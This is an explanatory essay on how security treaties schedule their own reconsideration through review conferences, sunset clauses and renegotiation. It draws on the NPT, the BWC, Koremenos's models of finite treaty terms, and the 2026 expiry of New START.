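# Review Conferences, Sunset Clauses and Periodic Renegotiation in Security Treaties

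## How treaties schedule their own reconsideration

Review conferences, sunset clauses and scheduled renegotiations are ways for governments to agree in advance to reconsider a security treaty. A treaty fixes obligations at one moment, but the weapons it covers, the science behind them and the balance of power between its members keep changing. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), a 15-year agreement to cut their long-range nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union dissolved within months. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which bars most states from acquiring nuclear arms and commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, entered into force in 1970 and now binds 191 countries. The president of its latest review conference, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, warned that at the treaty's age "some of the best machines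 can start to creak", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

Time limits are common in treaties of every kind. Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that the typical one has a finite duration, a choice that political scientists have modelled formally. Treaties that end on reaching their goal are much harder to find. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the termination clauses of START, the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Paris Agreement on climate change and several other treaties. None named a condition that would end the whole treaty once met. Reconsideration usually comes from a scheduled date or a government that wants to leave.

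### What happens if nobody acts

Review conferences, sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation can follow similar schedules. They differ most in the default, which is the legal position if the parties do nothing or try to agree and fail.

| Instrument | What it is | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Review conference | A meeting of the states parties, usually every five years, to examine how a treaty is working | The treaty stays in force unchanged |
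| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a treaty, or one obligation in it, on a set date unless the parties act | The treaty or obligation ends |
| Extension vote | A decision, near the end of a fixed term, on whether the treaty continues and for how long | Usually expiry, but the text may provide otherwise |
| Scheduled renegotiation | A date, fixed in advance, on which the parties must bargain again over the terms or the treaty's survival | The old terms continue or lapse, depending on the text |
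| Implementation deadline | A date by which a state must finish a task, such as destroying a stockpile | The duty remains and the state is in breach |
| Stocktake | A scheduled assessment of collective progress that does not reopen the text | Obligations stay as they were |
| Withdrawal clause | A provision letting a state leave after a notice period | The state remains a party |
| Formal amendment | A change to the text that states accept as law | The old text continues |

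A failed review has little legal effect. The NPT's 2026 conference closed after four weeks without an agreed outcome document, the third in a row to do so. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, reminded reporters afterwards that the treaty's legal obligations remained. The next review is due in 2031. Article VIII(3) of the treaty provides for the review but contains no guidance on what document, if any, should come out of it, as Hartwell and Spilman point out in *The False Binary* (2026). A deadlocked conference usually issues a procedural report on its activities. In 2015 the parties adopted the part of the draft about the organisation of their work but could not agree on the substantive part, as the conference papers collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) show.

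Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, the parties must renew some arrangements to keep them, according to *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a guide for diplomats by Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021). The convention has no standing organisation, only an Implementation Support Unit, which had a staff of three when the guide was written and closes unless the parties extend its mandate. The parties must also decide whether to continue the intersessional programme, a series of meetings of states parties and experts between two reviews. A deadlocked review conference therefore leaves the ban in force but can close the unit.

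Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention required only one review conference, five years after the treaty entered into force. Reviews have continued at five-year intervals because successive conferences decided to extend the practice. Other treaties let their parties call a review conference but set no date for one, so the clause can go unused for decades, as the one in the Antarctic Treaty has.

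An expiry date puts the burden of acting on the governments that want a treaty's limits to continue, and they must act together. New START, a 2010 successor to START, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The parties used the extension, and the treaty has since expired. Drafters can instead let a treaty continue automatically after a fixed term. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, had a minimum term of about 14 years, after which it would continue until a signatory gave two years' notice. A single government could end the treaty for everyone without giving a reason, as Japan did.

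When a treaty's extension depends on a vote, it can be unclear what happens if the parties fail to decide. Article X(2) of the NPT called for a conference 25 years after entry into force, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. The article included no option to end the treaty and no rule for what would happen if the conference could not decide. The parties resolved the uncertainty in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely.

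When a state misses an implementation deadline, the treaty stays in force and the state must still meet the obligation. It is also in breach unless the treaty lets it obtain more time. For instance, parties to the Paris Agreement were required to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September. The others remained parties and still had to submit a plan.

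Arms control treaties commonly let a state withdraw at any time if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice period is three months under the NPT and the BWC, and twelve under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Three months is relatively short. In a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile. Because states can withdraw, a treaty of unlimited duration can still end. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted US and Soviet missile defences, had no end date, but it ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

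### The fallback rules of treaty law

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* supplies the rules when a treaty has no clause of its own. Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave, as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state with that right must give at least twelve months' notice. A multilateral treaty does not end merely because withdrawals reduce its membership below the number it needed to enter into force.

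Treaties are permanent by default, and Koremenos suggests that finite terms can be read as deliberate departures from that default. When a treaty ends, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases the parties from performing it further, so a ceiling on warheads stops applying on the day of expiry. Rights and legal situations already created by performing the treaty survive.

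Article 62 allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state may not rely on a change that its own breach caused. Citing the treaty text and the International Court of Justice, the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as well-established customary law that states may invoke only in exceptional circumstances.

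Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw from a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change. This condition probably makes the article hardest to use in treaties that provide for review. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, requires the review to take account of new scientific and technological developments. A government that accepted this clause would find it awkward to argue later that nobody expected the science to change, though it could raise the matter at a review conference.

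### The course of a review conference

Preparation starts months or years ahead, when a preparatory committee of the states parties settles the agenda and procedure, nominates officers and requests background papers. The BWC's committee long met for a few days in the spring before the conference to deal with procedure. In 2016 the parties added a second session on substance, which Revill and colleagues call a useful innovation. The conference itself typically lasts three weeks for the BWC and four for the NPT. It elects its president and opens with a general debate in which governments set out their positions and non-governmental organisations also speak. Delegates then go through the treaty article by article, in a Committee of the Whole at the BWC and in several main committees at the NPT, and propose language on how each provision has worked. A drafting committee and the president turn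 these proposals into a draft final document, with the help of informal consultations. The BWC's document normally has two parts, which UN Geneva's *Seventh Review Conference of Biological Weapons Convention Adopts Final Document* (2011) lists as a declaration on the articles and a series of decisions and recommendations. The last step is adoption by consensus, without a vote, so any one state can block the text by objecting. The BWC's rules permit a vote after a 48-hour delay, but as of 2021 the parties had never held one. A president who sees that consensus is out of reach may decide not to put the draft forward, as Viet did in 2026 after four versions.

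### What a final document can change

A review conference's final document does not change the treaty's text, even if every delegation accepts it. That requires a formal amendment, which governments normally have to ratify at home. Under Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, every party must be notified of a proposed amendment and may help negotiate it, but the amendment does not bind parties that decline to join. In a treaty with 191 members, this could create two regimes, because states that accept the amendment owe one another the new duties while the old text still governs their relations with the other parties.

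Article VIII of the NPT sets a stricter rule. An amendment needs approval by a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. States routinely amend agreements, and Koremenos counts 248 modified in 2013, against 500 new ones. But the two governments in a bilateral agreement can settle on a change more easily than nearly two hundred, which rarely all want the same one.

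Large treaties therefore develop mostly through politically binding commitments, which are promises in a conference document that other states expect a government to keep but that are not treaty law. The parties disagree about how far these commitments bind them. Stoiber recounts in *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000* (2003) that at a preparatory meeting in 2003, Cuba regarded certain language in the NPT's 2000 final document as binding on everyone, while the United States did not consider itself bound by all of it. Practice has been closer to the American view. Hartwell and Spilman observe that nuclear-weapon states have frequently reinterpreted or disregarded agreed language in later review cycles.

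Parties to a treaty can make agreements that have more legal effect than a promise but do not amend the treaty. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties on its meaning or application. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN body of jurists that prepared the Vienna Convention's draft, concluded that such an agreement can have legal consequences even if it is not itself binding. It also found that states and courts give the parties wide latitude in interpreting a treaty, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of its words, but that nobody should presume the parties intended to modify it.

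Stoiber gives the example of Article III of the NPT, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that track nuclear material, under "the Agency's safeguards system". If a review conference agreed by consensus that this phrase includes the more intrusive inspections of the IAEA's 1997 Model Additional Protocol, its statement would have legal effect without an amendment to the treaty. If the attempt failed, however, opponents could cite the failure as evidence that this interpretation lacked support.

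The BWC's parties use the term "additional understanding" for a review conference's agreed statement of what an article means or requires. It is doubtful that the NPT's disarmament language belongs in the same class. Several final documents refer to Article VI, the duty to pursue disarmament, and lawyers often treat those passages as agreed interpretations of the article. *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Disarmament* (Hayashi 2020) finds that view difficult to maintain. A sentence that settles the meaning of a phrase seems a better candidate for an agreed interpretation than a list of steps that governments say they will take.

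Readers can judge a scheduled reconsideration by whether it changed what states had to do (by amendment, by agreed interpretation or only by promise), whether it kept the treaty alive, and who gained leverage from it. Leverage depends heavily on what happens if the parties fail to agree. A government content with the existing text risks little by blocking a review, since the text stays in force. Under an expiry date, the side that would miss the treaty least has the advantage, because the other side must offer concessions to win its consent. The NPT's parties faced a bargain of that sort only once, in 1995, when the nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty and the other members had votes to trade.

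## Why states choose a fixed term or an open-ended treaty

Finite terms are typical in Koremenos's random sample of agreements, where over 80 per cent of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones have an end date. This seems to conflict with the conventional view in international relations that states make promises credible by tying their own hands. A promise that lapses in ten years binds a state only loosely, so a government that wants a treaty to last seems to have good reason to avoid an expiry date.

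The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has offered two formal explanations for fixed terms. In her 2001 model, states do not know how a treaty will divide its gains, and a fixed term lets them correct the division once they find out. In her 2005 model, the fixed term serves as insurance against events that nobody controls.

### The learning model

Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) asks how states can make and keep an agreement when they are unsure who will gain most from it. It compares an agreement to an experience good, a product whose quality buyers discover only by using it. The paper models two states that care about the future and dislike risk. Writing a treaty that covers every possible future would take them too much effort. Negotiating and renegotiating also take effort, and breaking a promise carries a penalty. The states start with the same beliefs about what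 they do not know and revise them by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The simplest version of the model has two periods. Each state names the division of gains it expects, and if these do not match, there is no agreement. If they match, the states choose between a single agreement covering both periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. Both must pick the same option. After the first period, each state sees what it received. Under the single agreement, each then decides whether to honour the terms for the second period, and if one reneges, they bargain again. Under the two short agreements, they meet as scheduled to adjust the division of gains. Koremenos assumes that these talks reflect only what the states have learned, and that neither has become stronger or weaker in the meantime.

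The choice depends on agreement uncertainty and noise. Agreement uncertainty, Koremenos's term, is the variance of the gains the agreement might bring. As it rises, a risk-averse state places more value on the chance to renegotiate. Noise is the variance of everything else that affects outcomes and could be mistaken for an effect of the agreement. More noise makes renegotiation less valuable because the states learn less from the first period.

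*Loosening the Ties that Bind* also models an unlimited future, in which states choose between no agreement, one permanent agreement, and a finite agreement followed by a permanent one. In the last option, the finite agreement works as a trial period, and the states must also decide when to renegotiate. A longer trial yields more evidence but leaves a bad division in place longer.

### A worked example

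In a hypothetical example, two states sign a treaty that gives them a combined benefit of 100 a year for ten years, and each expects half. Without the treaty, each would have 40 a year. After three years, it becomes clear that one state is getting 70 a year and the other 30.

If the terms cannot change, the second state leaves, because it gets 30 a year under the treaty and would get 40 without it. Each state then gets 40 a year for the remaining seven years, or 280. If they can reset the division to 50/50, and renegotiating takes 20 from each, each gets 50 × 7 − 20 = 330. The favoured state would rather keep its 70 a year, but it loses that if the other state leaves. Renegotiation leaves both states better off than collapse as long as it takes less than (50 − 40) × 7 = 70 from each.

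If harvests, wars or exchange rates also push each state's yearly return up or down by a typical 5 (one standard deviation), a three-year average is accurate to about 3, so nobody could mistake a share of 30 for a share of 50. If the typical swing is 60, the average is accurate only to about 35. With swings that large, a state that began by thinking shares of 30, 50 and 70 equally likely, and then received an average of 30 a year, should still expect about 46 a year from the treaty, so it stays. At a renegotiation, the evidence would justify moving the terms by only about 4 a year, and the talks would still cost 20 each.

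| Years four to ten | Favoured state | Other state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division is clear, terms cannot change, other state leaves | 280 | 280 | 560 |
| Division is clear, terms reset to 50/50 | 330 | 330 | 660 |
| Noise hides the division, no renegotiation | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| Noise hides the division, renegotiation moves terms by 4 a year | 442 | 218 | 660 |

In the noisy case, neither state was about to leave, so the talks don't prevent a withdrawal. They leave the two states 40 worse off and barely change the imbalance. Waiting for better evidence is also slow. If one year's luck is independent of the next, halving the error takes four times as many years, which would extend the trial period from three years to twelve.

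Setting a date for talks in advance, rather than meeting whenever a state is unhappy, matters when breaking the treaty carries a heavy penalty. In the example as it stands, the losing state's threat to leave is believable, so the favoured state would agree to talks at any time and a fixed date adds nothing. But if retaliation or lost reputation would leave the losing state more than 70 worse off for walking out, it does better to stay and take its 30 a year, and the favoured state can ignore its complaints. A government that foresees this may refuse to sign an open-ended treaty. With a three-year term, the losing state can decline to renew without breaking any promise, so the favoured state has to bargain.

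A withdrawal clause serves some of the same purpose as an expiry date because it makes leaving easier, and Koremenos notes in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book, that the average agreement has one. But a state that invokes the clause has to act alone and in public, whereas an expiry date applies to every party. An expiry date also has drawbacks. If the division turns out to be fair, the parties still have to hold talks they did not need, and if the talks fail, they lose a treaty that both preferred to having none.

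### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Koremenos used the NPT as the main case for the learning model. When governments negotiated it in the 1960s, they did not know which countries would join, so they could not tell how much security it would bring or to whom. They were also unsure how it would affect their civilian nuclear industries and economies, and what political disadvantages it would bring. Some Europeans feared that it would obstruct European integration. Switzerland told the negotiating committee in Geneva that an unlimited commitment was "hardly conceivable" in such a fast-moving field, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of the treaty's extension.

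During the treaty's first 25 years, the review conferences let the parties jointly assess how it was working. The fear about European integration proved groundless, and other doubts shrank. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty permanently. This matched the sequence in the full version of the model, a trial period followed by a permanent agreement.

The NPT fits Koremenos's model better on learning than on renegotiation. In the model, states use the end of the trial to correct the division of gains, whereas the NPT's parties extended the same text they had signed. The Cold War also ended during the trial period, so a government looking back in 1995 would have struggled to separate the treaty's effect on its security from that of the Soviet collapse. If it was that hard to isolate the treaty's effect, then under the model the parties had less reason to want a trial in the first place. A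 simpler possible explanation is that some governments wanted a permanent treaty, others did not, and they compromised on a fixed number of years. One case cannot show which explanation is right, though the Swiss statement indicates that negotiators had uncertainty in mind.

### Fixed terms as insurance

The 2001 model deals with uncertainty that experience can remove, but some uncertainty persists because new shocks keep arriving. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) argued that states may decline to commit themselves if they expect circumstances to change what they gain from an agreement, and that a finite term insures them against this risk. She predicted that states would use finite terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are more burdensome.

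The earlier numbers can illustrate all three. Suppose that neither state can leave, and that a shock after year three will tilt the division to 70/30, with even odds on which side it favours. Under an open-ended treaty, each state would gain either 490 or 210 over the next seven years, an average of 350. A fixed term lets them reset the division to 50/50, which gives each a certain 330 after the losses from renegotiating. A risk-neutral state prefers the gamble. Risk aversion is commonly modelled by assuming that a state's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its gains. Such a state would value the gamble at only about 321 and would take the fixed term. If the shock could tilt the division no further than 55/45, the same state would value the gamble at about 348 and would prefer the open-ended treaty. It would also prefer the open-ended treaty under the 70/30 shock if renegotiating reduced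 each side's gains by more than about 29.

Koremenos's best example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which propped up prices by giving each exporting country a quota that also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers, whose capacity was growing fast, wanted room to increase their share. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the fight over quotas would have been intractable without a limited term. Every member could accept the 1962 shares for a few years. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of exports fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The case strains one assumption of the 2001 model, because the parties clearly responded to changes in members' economic weight as well as to new information.

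### The statistical test

Koremenos tested the 2005 predictions on a random sample of the more than 50,000 agreements in the UN's register. She kept only agreements between at least two states that required or allowed some observable behaviour, and she excluded most of those that only implemented an earlier agreement. One group of researchers judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve. A separate group recorded its design, including whether it had an end date, so that knowing the design would not bias the judgement of the problem. The measures included uncertainty and the states' relative aversion to risk. The results strongly supported the predictions.

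A 2009 description of the data by Koremenos covers 145 agreements, 25 of them on security. Her researchers found high uncertainty in 66 per cent of the sample, including 80 per cent of economic agreements, 68 per cent of security agreements, 48 per cent of environmental agreements and 43 per cent of human rights agreements. The economic and environmental figures are close to the shares of agreements in those fields that have finite terms, which are over 80 per cent and just over half, although those shares come from a later and larger version of the sample. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, but it could also arise if trade and finance officials habitually write end dates into agreements.

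To score an agreement as highly uncertain, a researcher had to argue either that shocks could substantially shift the division of gains or that nobody could be sure how the agreement would work in practice. The first kind of uncertainty belongs to the insurance model and the second to the learning model, so a positive result supports both models but cannot distinguish between them. The scoring also requires judgement. For a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius, the researchers found high uncertainty partly because the economist James Meade had predicted economic and political instability for the island in 1961. Koremenos acknowledges that inferring the problem behind an agreement is much less straightforward than recording its design, where independent coders typically disagreed on about 4 per cent of the questions.

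Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, reanalysed the question and found that earlier agreements between the same partners also matter. This is a serious objection to a sample that counts each renegotiated agreement as a new case. The United States and Taiwan, for example, signed four agreements on surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, dropping tobacco and tallow from some of the later ones and adding detail on supply periods and shipping. By the fourth, they had a decade of dealings to draw on, which a statistical model would miss if it treated that agreement as an isolated bargain between two governments facing an uncertain market. The finding does not overturn the learning model, in which experience is supposed to reduce uncertainty, but it means some of the learning happens outside the agreement under study.

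The test explains why governments choose finite terms. It is much harder to tell whether those terms help cooperation survive, because governments do not assign end dates at random. If they put them in the agreements most exposed to shocks, those agreements would break down more often than others even if the end dates helped. The register also contains only agreements that governments concluded. It does not record talks that collapsed for want of an end date, or show which treaties would have been stronger without one. Koremenos suggests that states seldom renege partly because they have chosen their terms well, but they would also seldom renege if they mostly promised what they were going to do anyway.

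Twenty-five security agreements are also too few to show much about how end dates affect arms control, though they are enough to show that uncertainty is common in the field.

### Whether an end date weakens the promise

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko defends the view that lasting agreements are more serious. Nyarko compared US treaties, which need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, with executive agreements, which do not. Using agreements from 1982 to 2012, Nyarko found that treaties stay longer on the government's official list of agreements in force, even after allowing for the president, the subject and the partner country. Nyarko concluded that a treaty signals a deeper commitment than an executive agreement.

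Koremenos replied that Nyarko's analysis left out how long the parties had meant each agreement to last. An agreement that ends may have failed or may have run its planned course, and Nyarko's method does not distinguish the two. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's own sample that involved the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to address an uncertain problem and to have an end date. She compared a finite agreement to a course of treatment, which has not failed if it stops because the patient has recovered. She also argued that a permanent agreement can require little change in a state's behavior. The international convention against racial discrimination has no end date, but in her view the coffee agreements demanded a bigger departure from what the United States would otherwise have done.

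Koremenos seems right on the narrow point, since how long an agreement stays on a list is weak evidence of commitment unless one knows how long it was supposed to stay there. Her stronger claim is that, under common conditions, a finite term is what makes a commitment credible. The coffee case makes this plausible, but a proper test would compare how well states comply with finite and open-ended agreements that address similar problems, and neither scholar's data include that comparison.

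Governments may also choose a short term because it lets them finish the negotiation. When an agreement will last for decades, even a small advantage in the initial terms is worth a great deal, so each side has more reason to hold out. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as finite-term and other short-term agreements. They advise negotiators to treat this as a trade-off between speed and durability. Some of the difference may be due to subject matter, if the hardest subjects tend to produce both long talks and open-ended agreements.

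### When governments reopen a treaty

Koremenos's models explain why governments provide for renegotiation. There is also some evidence on when they renegotiate, mostly from bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Almost all of these treaties let a party withdraw or renegotiate after a set number of years, usually ten. More than 2,000 came into force between 1962 and 2007, and governments had carried out 177 renegotiations by 2010. About 60 per cent of these produced a new treaty, and the rest amended the old one.

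Governments seem to have learned from being sued. States that faced more arbitration claims from foreign investors were more likely to renegotiate their investment treaties, even after accounting for other political and economic factors. South Africa rethought its policy after European investors challenged its rules on black ownership in mining, even though the case was settled. Disputes could also lead a state towards stronger commitments. China, whose investments abroad were growing, saw disputes rise in the late 1990s and began to offer and seek stronger protection for investors.

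This supports the idea that governments learn from using an agreement, but it gives less support to the idea that they need a set date to act on what they learn. About a quarter of the renegotiations took place in a treaty's first nine years, before most of the initial terms had ended, and most governments let the date pass when it arrived. The comparison with treaties that expire is imperfect, because the clauses in investment treaties allow talks without requiring them. Some governments have preferred to leave. Between 1995 and 2021, states unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties, and India ended 75 of them.

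Learning can also destroy an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements that favour one side and that any party can quit at any time. At the start nobody knows which side is favoured, and the parties find out only as disputes arise. In the model, such agreements are certain to end, because each dispute reveals more about who is losing. In Koremenos's model, the same discovery leads to a new division of the gains. On this view, a treaty that reveals who is losing without offering the losers better terms may be less likely to last than one in which nobody can tell who is losing.

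All of these models treat a state as a single actor with fixed aims, which elections make unrealistic. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018) modelled talks in which one government may lose office before they end, and any deal it signs becomes the starting point for its successor. They found that the prospect of a change of government affects how the gains are divided. It can also make an agreement more likely or prevent one, depending on how far the two governments' interests conflict with each other and with those of the voters. For example, a foreign government that fears a hostile successor might concede more now to secure a better starting point for later talks, while one that expects a friendlier successor has reason to wait.

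In Koremenos's model, states renegotiate only because they have learned something about the agreement. But a new government may also reopen an agreement simply because its goals differ from its predecessor's. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as recent examples of arrangements that a later administration might not honour.

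## New START and the Iran nuclear deal: agreements that end on a date

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Less than four months earlier, the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had reached its end date. Russia had already stopped carrying out much of New START in 2023, and President Donald Trump had taken the United States out of the Iran deal in 2018.

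### The terms of New START

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It covered strategic weapons, the long-range systems each country could use to strike the other: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. Article II of the *New START Treaty* gave the parties seven years to bring their forces under the limits below, and each could choose its own mix of weapons.

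| What counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 |
| Deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and bombers | 800 |

The limit of 800 made it harder for either side to store many spare launchers and suddenly put them into service, as Liang and Kimball (2026) explain in *New START on the Brink*. The warhead limit was looser than it looked, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many weapons it could carry.

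Each side could check compliance with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. Article X barred the other side from interfering with them or hiding weapons from them. Article XI added inspections. Inspectors could check the number of deployed weapons at missile, submarine and air bases. Elsewhere they could check stored weapons and confirm that others had gone out of service. New START was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on an individual missile. The parties also kept a shared database, notified each other of changes to it, and exchanged some telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight.

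Article XIV of New START set a ten-year term, which a new agreement could cut short, and allowed an extension of up to five years. A longer term would have required an amendment, which under Article XV had to go through the same ratification as the treaty itself. The treaty also had the usual withdrawal clause, with three months' notice.

### The deadlines of 2009, 2021 and 2026

START expired on 5 December 2009, before its successor was ready. A 2002 treaty still limited deployed warheads to 2,200, but it had no verification measures of its own, so for 14 months neither government had a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic forces. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told Congress in June 2010 that without a new treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing".

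The loss of inspections gave both governments a reason to conclude New START, but it did not hurry the US Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) counts more than 20 hearings. Opponents led by Senator Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan and budget for modernising American weapons, and the Obama administration responded with plans to spend an average of $8.5 billion a year on the nuclear weapons complex. Kyl remained opposed, but the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, and both countries met its limits by the 2018 deadline.

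New START's ten-year term was due to end on 5 February 2021. Late in 2020, the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021 and agreed with Vladimir Putin on 3 February to extend the treaty by the full five years. If New START had entered into force three weeks earlier, it would have expired while Trump was still in office and the two sides still disagreed over his conditions.

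The extension preserved the limits, but inspections, which the parties had paused in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. It stopped exchanging data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States did the same in response. Putin said Russia would resume participation only if Washington ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. The treaty provides for withdrawal but not suspension, and the US government found Russia in breach.

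Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits, and it seems to have largely done so. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. American officials reached this judgement through national technical means, without inspections.

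On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer included no verification. Trump called it a good idea, but the Russian foreign ministry said on 4 February 2026 that Washington had not formally responded. Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the two sides reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding during talks in Abu Dhabi, and that the Kremlin confirmed this but US officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February.

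### What each side has done since

On the day New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. A day later, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that New START had left out Russia's larger stock of tactical nuclear weapons, which generally have a shorter range. He wanted future arms control to take account of every Russian nuclear weapon and address China's build-up, and he noted that the president could order the deployment of US warheads held in reserve. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the treaty's limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them.

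The Federation of American Scientists estimated how many warheads each country could add to its deployed forces:

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 (800 to 900 in theory) | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

If both countries loaded every system fully, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, although the Federation considers that highly unlikely. Bombers would be quickest, since crews could load weapons already stored at American bases within days or weeks. Submarines would have to return to port in turn, which would take many months. In July 2025, before Putin made his offer, Congress provided $62 million to begin reopening submarine launch tubes that the navy had converted to comply with New START. The work was to take place after 1 March 2026. Congress could schedule it for just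 after the treaty ended because the end date was known in advance.

Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published six months after the treaty expired, reported that Washington had declined a dialogue under current conditions. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the statement also set no timetable, and that Putin said it had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

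A day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to the state broadcaster RT's *Рябков* (2026). The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) likewise reported in December that no negotiations were under way. It blames Trump for turning down Putin's offer, though Russia says he never formally answered it.

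### Whether the end date caused the collapse

The legal position gives some support to the claim that the sunset clause ended New START. The parties had already used the one extension the treaty allowed. To keep binding limits, they would have needed an amendment or a new treaty, either of which would have required a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Letting the limits lapse required no decision from anyone. Trump did not have to give notice, cite extraordinary events or even reply to Putin. If the treaty had been open-ended, the same inaction would have left its limits in force.

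But much of the treaty had stopped working years before it expired in 2026. Inspections had ceased almost six years earlier and data exchanges three years earlier, so the expiry mainly ended the legal force of numerical limits that each side was monitoring from a distance. The COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine had caused the breakdown.

Treaties without an end date have also collapsed. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001 because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, also of unlimited duration, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Trump administration accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, gave notice in February 2019 and withdrew that August.

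It is less clear that Trump would have withdrawn from New START. He left the INF Treaty after a long dispute over a particular missile, but in 2025 he welcomed the idea of keeping New START's limits and then did nothing about it. An open-ended treaty would probably have survived that indifference for a while, though without inspections. The end date therefore helps explain why the legal limits ended in 2026, and with so little political effort. It does not explain why the two governments had no successor ready, since they had replaced START after it expired and extended New START at its first deadline.

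### The argument about China

The US government also declined to prolong the limits because New START bound only the United States and Russia. US officials increasingly argued that a two-party treaty was no longer suitable when China's arsenal was growing quickly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

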